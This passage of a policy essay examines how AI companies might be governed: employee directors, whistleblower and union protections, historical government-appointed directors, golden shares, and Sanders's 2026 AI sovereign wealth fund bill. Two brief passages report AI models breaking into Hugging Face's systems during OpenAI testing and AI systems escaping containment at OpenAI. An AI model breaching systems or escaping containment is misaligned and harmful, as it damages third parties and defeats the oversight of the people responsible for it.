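The argument that staff see danger early has some support. An article in IPS Journal, a political magazine, describes Google employees who urged the company to reject all classified military work because they could not otherwise be sure it would not cause harm. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2021 handbook chapter, points out that even technically reliable systems can cause harm. Employees who know how customers use a product may notice such harms before anyone reports a fault.

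But employees do not always see a problem first. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack several days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Knowledge is also uneven within a company, and a few safety researchers may understand a worrying test result that the sales and legal staff voting in the same election have never heard of.

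Some employees have influence even without votes because they are hard to replace. An essay from the research institute Brookings quotes a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art AI model, though it adds that the number had since grown. Threats to resign brought Altman back, and a petition helped to end Google's ethics council. These methods work best when much of the staff agrees, so they are unsuitable when a minority has noticed something the others have missed. They will also become less effective if AI systems take over more of the researchers' work, whereas a legal right to a board seat would not depend on employees being hard to replace.

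A more serious difficulty is that employees' own wealth depends on the company's value. Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. If delaying a product cut the company's value by 10%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000. The law could require employee directors to give up their shares while in office (Anthropic's trustees own none), but the colleagues who elected them would still own theirs.

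Staff may not always vote for profit. More than 1,100 technology workers signed a statement in July 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of advanced AI, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. The statement shows that many employees want a slower pace if every company adopts it, but it gives little evidence of whether they would overrule their own managers and let a competitor get ahead.

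Even employees with no shares would be a poor sample of the public. They are few and highly paid, and many chose the job because they believe in the technology. A translator who loses work to a chatbot has no vote at the company that made it, and neither does a parent whose child uses it. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) instead recommends funding worker and community organisations so that they can take part wherever the key decisions happen.

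Ferreras's case for employee seats combines two claims. The first is that employees are well placed to tell a board what is happening inside the company and to object when managers hide it, which is a good reason to give them seats. The second is that employees can decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable. This does not follow from the first, and adding more employee seats would not make employees representative of the public. Including data labellers would let more people vote for these board members, but most people whom AI affects would still have no vote.

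### Whistleblower protection and unions

Protecting employees who report danger would take much less control away from companies than giving employees votes. The signatories of the 2024 letter said existing protection fell short because whistleblower law mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal, Computer Weekly reported. Ferreras adds that companies can offset such protection with generous departure packages tied to silence. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

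California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken another law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass their reports to senior officers and directors at least every quarter. These reports give a board some of the information an employee director might have brought.

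Whistleblowers can warn an authority but cannot decide what the company does. An employee director could vote against a release, but would have to keep the board's papers confidential and might never see the evidence that a safety tester has. Whistleblower protections and employee board seats would work better together, because a tester could alert a director elected by colleagues and still go to a regulator if the board ignored them both.

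A union can organise a strike and draw on support from other industries. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that some AI workers are political actors in their own right and that formal governance is not enough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to Google's defence contracts.

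Unions can also admit people whom a company does not count as employees. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google staff founded in 2021, accepts contractors without needing a law like the one the Spanish committee proposes. But American law generally requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions. A union at an AI developer could demand talks about night shifts for safety testers, but the company could refuse to discuss whether to release the model they were testing.

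## Directors appointed by governments

Unlike a company's employees, an elected government can claim to speak for a whole country. American presidents have appointed directors to private companies since the nineteenth century, but few of these directors visibly changed what their company did, partly because of the laws that created their seats.

### The Union Pacific railway

Congress created the Union Pacific company in 1862 to build the eastern part of the first railway across the United States. Private investors owned it, but it relied on federal land and loans. The founding act, which the educational site DocsTeach reproduces, called for shareholders to elect at least 13 directors and let the president appoint two more, who could not own stock in the railway. Shareholders chose 30 directors in October 1863, according to the National Park Service, far outnumbering the government's two.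 In 1864 Congress raised the government's seats to five and set the number of elected directors at 15.

The 1864 law also gave the government directors unusually good access. It required at least one of them to sit on every committee. They had to visit the line as often as they needed to understand its condition, and report to the Secretary of the Interior. They knew they were there to protect the government's interests, because the government was one of the railway's largest creditors.

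The government-appointed directors of the Union Pacific Railroad did not prevent one of the century's most notorious frauds. The railway's leading investors also owned Crédit Mobilier, the company that built much of the line, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost. Infoplease's *Union Pacific Railroad* describes Crédit Mobilier as a short-lived holding company that took in most of the railway's liquid assets. Its backers sold shares cheaply to members of Congress, whose goodwill they needed.

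After the scandal broke in 1872, the House of Representatives investigated and censured two of its members. One was James Brooks of New York, who had been a government director of the railway and had taken shares in Crédit Mobilier, the railway's builder, in his son-in-law's name. The law barred him from owning stock in the railway but did not mention stock in its builder.

### Three votes at Comsat

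Congress tried again in 1962 with the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which was to run the American part of a global satellite network. Levin (1965) calls the law a compromise in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*. Congress did not give the system to the existing telephone and telegraph companies, but it did not exclude them either, and it rejected any form of government ownership. The act, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, made Comsat a for-profit company and stated that it was not a government agency.

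The president appointed three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's consent. The telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. In a dispute between those two groups, the president's three would have held the deciding votes. AT&T, the largest shareholder, also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites, so such disputes were easy to imagine.

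President Lyndon Johnson's first three choices were George Meany, the head of the main American union federation; Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California; and Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors. All three were already running large organisations, and the act gave them no staff or special duties. It also did not specify how a director chosen by the president should behave differently from one chosen by AT&T.

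Comsat also came under ordinary company law, so the three presidential directors had the same duty to the company as the other directors. If cheaper international calls would have helped the public but cost Comsat money, a presidential director had no clear legal ground for supporting them, though the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's prices, did. In a 1965 Harvard Law Review article, the law professor Herman Schwartz criticised Congress for leaving the directors' role vague. Congress kept the three seats when it changed the rules for Comsat's board in 1969, as the amended text published by JAXA shows. There is little evidence that the people who held them ever changed an important decision.

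### Fannie Mae's empty seats

Fannie Mae buys home loans from American lenders so that they can lend more. It became a private company with a public purpose in 1968. Its charter gave it eighteen directors. The president appointed five, some of whom had to come from fields such as housebuilding and mortgage lending. So the law reserved some of the public's seats for people from industries that depended on Fannie Mae. The president's appointees served one-year terms and, like the elected directors, owed their duty to the company and its shareholders.

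Presidential appointees sat on Fannie Mae's board for most of the period from 1998 to 2003, when senior managers were manipulating the accounts to reach profit targets. The company's regulator, OFHEO, found that Franklin Raines, the chairman and chief executive, received more than $90 million over those years, over $52 million of which depended directly on earnings per share. OFHEO blamed the board for not being well enough informed and for failing to act independently of Raines. In an earlier report on similar failures at Fannie Mae's sister company, Freddie Mac, OFHEO had complained that presidential appointees served too briefly to play a meaningful role.

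President George W. Bush stopped filling the five presidential seats on Fannie Mae's board in 2004. His administration wanted to abolish them, partly because they encouraged investors to believe that the government backed the company. Inman (2007), a property news service, reported that by May 2007 Fannie Mae had eleven directors and all five presidential seats were vacant. Congress abolished the seats in July 2008, when Fannie Mae was close to collapse, and the government took control of the company that September.

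Before the change in 2008, the appointed directors had too little power to protect the public. Fannie Mae's whole board now answers to the head of the federal agency in charge of the company. Under its code of conduct, directors have "no duties to any person or entity except to the Conservator", which is that agency. In March 2025 the agency's new director, Bill Pulte, removed a number of directors at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chair of both boards.

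### General Motors and Leon Sullivan

Other reformers asked shareholders, rather than Congress, to create board seats for the public. American legal scholars had long looked to directors to make the power of large companies legitimate and to curb abuses by those who controlled them (Mitchell, 2009). In 1970 a group of young Washington lawyers, supported by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, bought twelve shares in General Motors (GM) and took the idea of public seats to its annual meeting.

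Campaign GM proposed adding three public representatives to General Motors' board of about two dozen. Its candidates were Betty Furness, who had advised President Johnson on consumer affairs; the biologist René Dubos; and Channing Phillips, a clergyman and civil rights leader. A second proposal called for a committee to study GM's effect on society. GM opposed both proposals, and each won less than 3% of the vote. In 1971 the campaign asked GM to let its employees, its dealers and the buyers of its cars nominate one director per group, but that proposal also failed badly.

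The pressure still led GM to set up a public policy committee of outside directors and, in January 1971, to appoint Leon Sullivan to the board. Sullivan was a Baptist minister in Philadelphia who had organised boycotts of firms that refused to hire Black workers and had founded a large job-training network. He was GM's first Black director. The company chose him itself, and he had no formal link to the campaign.

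At his first annual meeting, Sullivan spoke in favour of an Episcopal Church resolution calling on GM to leave South Africa. The rest of the board opposed it, and it won about 1% of the vote. In 1977 he published what became known as the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa. It required unsegregated workplaces, equal pay and more Black managers. GM was among the first twelve companies to sign, and well over a hundred eventually did.

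Sullivan also pressed GM to use more Black-owned dealers and suppliers. Opponents of apartheid complained that his principles gave companies a respectable reason to stay in South Africa. In 1987 Sullivan himself concluded that the principles had not worked and called for American companies to leave the country. GM had already announced in October 1986 that it would leave. By then it also faced a weak South African economy, new American sanctions and campaigns for investors to sell its shares, so nobody can say how much Sullivan contributed.

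He was probably the most influential public-interest director in American history, although he never had more than one vote. He had his own following, so he could appeal to people outside the board when his colleagues disagreed with him, and removing him would have hurt GM badly. Few people a government or company might appoint have that protection.

### Stone's public directors

In his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*, Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed a system that would work without someone like Leon Sullivan. *The Conscience of a Corporation* (Hirschtick, 1976) summarises the book in detail.

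Stone began by asking why fines and lawsuits so often failed to change how companies behaved. The company pays the fine, so its shareholders bear the loss, while the managers responsible usually keep their jobs. Those managers may not have known about the problem, because each division has its own targets and its staff have reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. Courts often accept ignorance as a defence.

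A public director can miss a serious risk if it is left out of the board papers. Suppose that a drug company's laboratory finds a dangerous side effect. The head of the laboratory needs the drug to succeed, so he or she reports only a few unresolved questions. By the time the drug reaches the board, the papers contain only a sales forecast and a launch date. A public director who attends the meeting and reads every page will still vote for the launch. OpenAI's directors described a similar lack of information when they said they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

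Stone thought a seat would achieve little unless its holder had the time, staff and information to find out what was happening below board level. His "general public directors" would work half-time, or about 1,000 hours a year. By comparison, a director who attends eight one-day meetings a year and spends a day preparing for each works about 130 hours. The general public directors would have nine main tasks, including checking that the company obeyed the law, acting as its "super-ego", and running a hotline for employees who saw something wrong.

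A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint the public directors, and the number at each company would depend on its sales or assets. Only the very largest companies, 262 by the 1973 business rankings, would need them. For smaller firms and harder problems, a court or an agency would instead appoint a "special public director" to a company that had repeatedly broken the law, or to an industry with a particular danger, such as asbestos.

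Stone also wanted to change how companies were organised below the board. A heavily polluting company, for example, would have to appoint a vice-president for environmental affairs, and the law would punish that person for doing the job badly even if no harm had yet resulted. The company would hold hearings and study the likely impact of its major decisions. Managers would then have to produce the information that a public director needed.

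Hirschtick admired the plan but thought it asked too much of the general directors. Stone partly agreed, but wrote that the system would be worth having even if it served only as a "more obtrusive, nagging reminder" of a company's obligations than the flag over its factories. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of how companies hide bad news, since reminding directors of their obligations does not uncover a laboratory report kept from them.

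The idea seemed promising for a time. *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, concluded that it might be premature but that lawyers could no longer ignore it. Congress never created Stone's commission. American companies did add many more independent directors over the following decades, but came to see those directors' job as protecting shareholders.

### The golden share in US Steel

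The US government again gained a role in a company's boardroom in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel. The government had threatened to block the sale on national security grounds, and Nippon won approval partly by promising to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and giving the president a golden share. European governments have long held such shares in companies they once owned or consider strategic. Holland & Knight (2025), an American law firm, cites Britain's golden share in the arms maker BAE Systems and France's in the defence company Thales, and notes that such shares are rare in the United States.

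The US Steel share gives the government the right to appoint and remove one independent director. It also lets the president veto decisions including cutting the promised investment, changing the company's name or headquarters, closing American plants, and moving jobs or production abroad. Trump holds these powers personally while he is president, and government departments will hold them under his successors, according to The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. The full national security agreement is secret, so Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* had to rely on the company's press release for the list of rights.

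The administration first used the share three months later, before it had appointed a director. US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then reversed the decision. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had intervened. The White House confirmed to Transport Topics (2025) that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

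The president did not fill the seat until November, when he appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department (Trump, 2025, *Letter of November 20, 2025*). In the same letter, he gave William Kimmitt, an under-secretary at the department, the power to approve or refuse the company's decisions. US Steel's board had seven members that summer, four of them American citizens, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). If Shapiro joined those seven, he had one of eight votes.

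Shapiro may well count as independent of the company, but he is hardly independent of the president. He keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. But US Steel is a Delaware corporation whose ordinary shares belong to Japan's Nippon. Shapiro, a federal lawyer, therefore owes a legal duty to US Steel, while the government may want to stop it from doing what Nippon thinks profitable. The veto creates no such conflict, because Kimmitt can use it simply for the government's purposes.

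The government's power over the company comes from the veto. It is too early to know what the director has contributed, but he can see the company's plans before it announces them, which might help the government intervene earlier than it did at Granite City.

The United Steelworkers union opposed both the sale and the golden share, but the share may have helped the union. When it began negotiating a new contract in 2026, the government could already stop US Steel from moving jobs overseas, a protection the union would normally have had to bargain for. But the share does not prevent the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) that the share would give the union strong leverage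 under a consistently pro-union president, and would be "a wild card" under any other.

### China's one per cent

In China, the state has bought board seats at technology companies for very little money. In 2013 Xi Jinping encouraged "special management shares", which would let the state keep some control over media companies while private investors paid for their growth. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered online news companies to adopt the system. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by a company that sells corporate data, traced the resulting stakes through Chinese company records. The table combines its findings with press reports.

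| Parent company | Year | State investor in its subsidiary | Reported rights or appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 2020 | Fund under the Cyberspace Administration | One of three directors, and a veto over certain matters |
| ByteDance | 2021 | The same fund and two other state bodies | One of three directors |
| Kuaishou | 2022 | Beijing's city broadcaster | A new director with apparent links to the broadcaster; the company denied that there was a veto |
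| Alibaba | 2023 | Fund under the Cyberspace Administration | A new director with the same name as an official there |
| Tencent | 2023 | Fund under the Cyberspace Administration | Not known |

ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese equivalent, Douyin, and develops AI models, including the chatbot Doubao. The Chinese state invested in a Beijing subsidiary that held the licences Douyin and the news app Toutiao need to operate, according to Business Insider India. ByteDance negotiated to keep the state out of the holding company that also includes its overseas businesses, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021).

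Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reported that the stake cost 2 million yuan, or about $309,000. Investors valued the whole group at $219 billion two years later. A subsidiary's shares are not directly comparable to the group's, but such a low price for a stake in a company of that size suggests that the state was acquiring rights rather than making an ordinary investment.

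The seat went to Wu Shugang, an official with long experience in monitoring online comment. The subsidiary's charter gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the group's three most senior executives and their pay. The board had three members, so he needed only one other vote for a majority. One of the other two directors was Zhang Fuping, the secretary of ByteDance's Communist Party committee.

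How Wu used these powers is much less clear. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites reports that he rarely attended meetings and that ByteDance usually dealt with the Cyberspace Administration directly. Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School told The China Project that such seats sometimes give the government insight into a company without giving it control. She said of the Party's cells inside companies that "systematically, we really don't know" how they affect decisions.

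The reason for the stake is also disputed. Sayari repeats media reports that China was responding to the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business. That attempt began in earnest in 2020, but The China Project cites a Reuters report that the government and ByteDance had agreed on the stake in late 2019. If so, the pressure to sell cannot have been the original reason, although it might have made China keener to complete the deal.

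There is no public evidence that Wu influenced ByteDance's AI models, and the state had little need for him to do so. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The agency that placed Wu on the board could therefore refuse to register a model whether or not he attended board meetings. A director can still give the state early knowledge of a company's plans, and perhaps remind the other directors that the state grants the licences.

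### The government of the day

When government directors have real influence, they may use it to benefit the people in office. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, makes this argument against government stakes in AI companies in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* The paper responds partly to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put government representatives on AI companies' boards, and partly to the stakes the Trump administration has taken in more than a dozen companies. The Forum expects officials to use their seats for political ends. It also fears that companies will use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and that customers will choose AI systems to please the White House.

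Granite City shows both sides of this objection. Trump had an obvious political interest in saving a steel plant, and by September Noah (2026) was arguing in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the golden share had put Trump in a difficult position before the vote. But the workers at the plant wanted it open, and their Democratic congresswoman celebrated the decision as a victory. Elected officials are supposed to respond to voters, whereas Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors never have to face them.

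The objection is stronger when a government's interests differ from the public's. A director who obeys the government can then do much more harm at an AI developer than at a steel company. If the developer forbids customers to use its models for mass surveillance and the security services want an exception, a director who depends on the president for a job would find it hard to defend the ban, and would have to keep the discussion confidential. The director might also learn which models can find weaknesses in computer networks and tell officials who would rather use the weaknesses than fix them.

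The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, also worries that one government would have a voice at every leading AI developer. US antitrust law bars the same person from being a director of two competing companies, but the government could send a different official to each and still coordinate them all. People who worry about a race between AI developers might see this coordination as the best reason for government directors, since Anthropic says it will slow its most advanced work only if its rivals do the same. A law that bound every developer could also coordinate them, and legislators would debate it in public.

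Political control could be less likely if the president did not appoint directors alone. Comsat's directors needed the Senate's approval and served fixed three-year terms, while Stone wanted a specialised commission to choose directors. But the Senate often confirms a president's allies, and Trump has dismissed members of several supposedly independent commissions since 2025. A company's charter could go further and let different institutions, such as the two parties' leaders in Congress, each fill a seat. It could also set a deadline after which someone else may fill a vacancy, so that a president could not defeat the arrangement by leaving seats empty, as Bush did at Fannie Mae.

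Another protection is to limit the government's powers, an approach most developed in European law. In 2002 the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Ministers could object only to specified decisions about strategic assets, they had to act within a deadline and give reasons, and the companies could challenge their objections in court. On the same day, the court ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because its terms gave ministers too much discretion. The US Steel agreement is weak by the Belgian standard because the public cannot read it.

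Stone's special public directors would probably be the least political of these designs if courts rather than agencies appointed them, because each director would deal with one company's violations or one industry's danger. After AI systems escaped at OpenAI in 2026, weak containment might have qualified as such a danger. A court could have appointed a director to OpenAI's board with a staff of security engineers, access to every test log and an instruction to report back to the judge, and ended the appointment once containment held.

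## The 2026 Senate bill for government directors at AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a public fund half of each AI company's stock and require the fund to elect as many directors as those shares allow. The bill would legally allow these directors to put public goals ahead of profit. By contrast, the directors whom presidents appointed to Comsat and Fannie Mae were a minority and owed their duty to the company. The bill is separate from Sanders's proposal to let workers elect 45% of large companies' boards.

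Sanders bases the public's claim on the material AI systems learn from, such as books, songs, computer code and online conversations. He argued in June that because the people's work is the foundation of AI, "they should have some say in the future of ...", according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*.

### Half of every class of stock

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would cover chip makers and robot manufacturers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them, and the two could not share directors. Google would have to give up its AI business. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate a less complete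 separation from Google and failed.

Companies would pay in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury. An investor's 10 shares would then be 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company would also owe the fund a matching share each time it later issued one, including to its own employees, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%.

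### Who would choose the directors

A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three). One member would represent labour. Others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing a large fund. Members would serve five-year terms. They could not hold a financial interest in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

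The commission would then choose the company directors, without a nomination by the president or a vote in the Senate. On 8 June, while still preparing the bill, Sanders had instead suggested that the president might nominate people to company boards and the Senate approve them, the Miami Herald reported. The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does not mention board representatives.

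The bill's annual reporting clause is carelessly drafted. It requires the commission to report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board", but commissioners may not sit on an AI company's board. Read literally, the clause requires no report on what the fund's actual directors did. The commission would still have to publish how it voted its shares at least every quarter.

### How many seats half the shares can win

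Sanders wrote in The New York Times that the government would have "an equal representation on each company's board". The bill instructs the commission to win the "largest number" of seats that its shares entitle it to, which neither guarantees the fund equal representation nor limits the fund to it.

The fund could fill every board seat, because under Delaware's default rule the candidates with the most votes win. Suppose the fund holds 100 of a company's 200 votes, and the owners of 20 other votes don't take part. The fund casts 100 of the 180 votes and wins every seat. The election would be tied only if all the other shareholders voted and agreed on the same rivals. A court might decide that half the shares "entitle" the fund to only half the seats, but the bill's text doesn't settle this. The fund's share of the votes could also grow if the company bought back shares from other investors.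 After a buyback of 10 shares, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190, a majority.

The effects would be odder at companies with special share classes, because the fund would receive half of each class. At Anthropic, it would hold as many Class T shares as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses them to elect four of the seven directors. The fund and the trust would have to agree on who fills those seats. The fund would also hold half the general vote, and the founders' share would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. If some ordinary shareholders didn't vote, the fund could fill the other three seats alone.

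At OpenAI, the fund would receive half of the Class N shares, which the nonprofit Foundation uses to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI normally needs the Foundation's consent to issue more of these shares, but the bill overrides any such rule. Sanders's bill makes no exception for a company that already has a body to protect its mission, so it could stop the two existing arrangements closest to what he wants from working.

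### The duty clause and the immunity clause

The fund's directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill declares that pursuing these goals is a proper purpose for a director, even if it costs the company or its other shareholders money. This provision would override state company law, the company's charter and directors' duty to balance competing interests in a public benefit corporation.

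This would be a large change at an ordinary Delaware company such as Nvidia, whose directors may help outsiders only if doing so serves long-term shareholder value. The bill would give the fund's directors a legal basis for putting the public first, which Comsat's presidential directors lacked. It would change less at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose directors may already put the mission ahead of the share price. Directors there must still normally weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety questions at OpenAI, while the fund's directors could disregard those interests.

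A second clause would protect the fund's representatives, and any action a board takes in accordance with the clause, from "liability or challenge on the ground that it advanced those goals". The American Action Forum interprets this as also giving immunity to other directors who side with the government's representatives, but the text names only the representatives and the board's action. The difference may be small in practice, though a private director might still want written protection. If shareholders cannot challenge a decision for serving public safety, they will find it hard to sue the director whose vote decided it.

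Directors already face little legal risk for an unprofitable decision if they explain it as good for the company in the long run. The immunity clause would matter most to directors who wanted to give a different reason openly, for example by recording in the minutes that they had delayed a product to protect the public and expected shareholders to lose money as a result. The clause covers only decisions made to protect the public, so shareholders could still sue over a bribe or a deal that enriched a director.

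The bill's weakness is that it doesn't rank the five goals or give anybody an express right to sue a representative who neglects them. A director could justify almost any decision by choosing a goal that favors it. Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians whom nobody can correct applies here, although the commission could at least decline to re-elect a director who had disappointed it.

### A contested release on a board of ten

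Suppose a developer's board has five directors from the fund and five elected by other shareholders. Safety testers report that a new model can find and exploit weaknesses in hospital computer systems. The managers have added safeguards and want to release it on Monday, before a competitor launches a similar model. The fund's five directors want another two months of testing, and the other five want to go ahead.

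A motion needs a majority to pass, so a five-to-five vote defeats it. If the company's rules require the board to approve releases, a tie blocks the release. If managers can release models without board approval, the fund's directors have to propose a motion to stop them, and a tie lets the release go ahead. The bill doesn't require board approval for releases, so at many companies a tie would favour the managers.

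The bill also doesn't name anyone to break a tie. On a German supervisory board, the chair would have a second vote, and at a German coal or steel company a neutral member would break the tie. Under the bill, the tie-breaker would depend on the company's own charter, which might give a casting vote to the chair or the chief executive. Otherwise the dispute would go back to the shareholders, who might also be evenly split. Delaware's courts can appoint a custodian to run a company if a lasting deadlock threatens it with irreparable injury, but that would take far longer than a weekend.

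The deadlock would most likely end with one director changing sides. The immunity clause would make this easier for a private director who quietly shared the testers' worries. But a director from the fund could instead switch after deciding that a delay threatened the company's solvency, which is also one of the five goals.

*First, Do No Harm*, the AI platform of Abdul El-Sayed's 2026 Senate campaign in Michigan, avoids the tie. It adopts Sanders's 50% ownership but would have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at the most advanced AI companies. On a board of ten, the public would choose six directors, enough to pass the motion to wait.

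### An owner that is also the regulator

The most serious criticism comes from people who share Sanders's aims. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that ownership would give the government a reason to loosen regulation, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers and users. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would also double, so its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

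Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this by leaving profit off the list of goals, except for "financial solvency". But it also creates a strong incentive to seek profit. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value a year ($350 billion), or more than $1,000 for every American. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year to all their shareholders. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, describes AI companies as "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects" in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

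A government director who voted to hold back a lucrative model could be voting to reduce a payment to every household in the country. Voters who expect the payment would notice if it shrank, as Alaska's oil fund payment did, from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office responds to the financial worry by saying that the companies, "not the federal government", would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the payments would still fall if the shares lost value, and the concern raised in Schneier on Security is the pressure to prevent that.

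### Competition and political control

The American Action Forum expects the plan to weaken competition because directors with the same five goals would vote alike at every company. It also fears that other directors would change their positions to avoid government retaliation. The bill forbids the commission to use its shares in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban. People worried about an AI race might want the fund to use its votes to slow several developers at once, and the ban might prevent that. It's unclear whether the ban applies to directors' votes or only to the commission's votes as a shareholder.

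Political control of the commission would depend on who held Congress. The majority leaders in each house would write the lists of candidates, which Sanders's office calls bipartisan. The committees' senior minority members would be consulted on five of the seven seats but have no role in choosing the chair and vice-chair. Up to four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, enough for a majority. The president would have 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, to guard against vacancies like those Bush left at Fannie Mae, but congressional leaders would have no deadline for sending the list.

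When asked about Trump's own interest in AI stakes, Sanders said he had no great confidence that the president would "do the right thing". But if Congress had passed the bill in 2026, Trump would have chosen the first commissioners from lists written by Republican leaders, and their five-year terms would have outlasted his presidency.

The supporters' best reply is that the present arrangement is also political but involves fewer people. "The public has got to have a significant seat at the table," Sanders told the Associated Press in an interview that Newsday published. He called the plan a major step away from giving total power to a few billionaires. This is a good argument for public authority over AI companies but a weaker one for this commission, because Congress could give a regulator power over releases without making it a shareholder.

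### Can Congress take half a company?

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights among the objections to the plan. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the bill offers none.

Its answer is to call the transfer an excise tax, since courts do not normally treat taxes as takings. But in Horne v. Department of Agriculture in 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, without paying for it. AI companies would probably argue that shares deserve the same protection. The government could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that investors would keep every share they already had. But each of those shares would represent half as much of the company as before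 and carry half as much voting power. Companies might also argue that the transfer is a tax on property, which the Constitution may require Congress to divide among the states by population. A legal challenge would be almost inevitable, and its outcome is uncertain.

### Money without a vote

The plans that OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed in 2026 were mainly about sharing AI's profits, not giving the public a say in the companies' decisions. In April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and its returns could go directly to citizens. OpenAI did not propose a board seat, and it left the fund's size and source of money to later discussion.

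Altman met Sanders in early June. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* reported that Altman supported the general principle but not a 50% stake, and did not commit to giving the public decision-making power. By July OpenAI was considering giving the US government 5% of the company if other developers did the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

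A 5% stake would give the government little power even if the shares carried votes. OpenAI's ordinary shares, for example, elect no directors. The stake would still create a conflict of interest because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" of the AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support owning AI stock. The administration had not decided how: Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Transferring OpenAI shares to a federal fund would require Congress to create the fund and choose an agency to hold the shares, according to *AI: Brought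 to You by the Feds?*.

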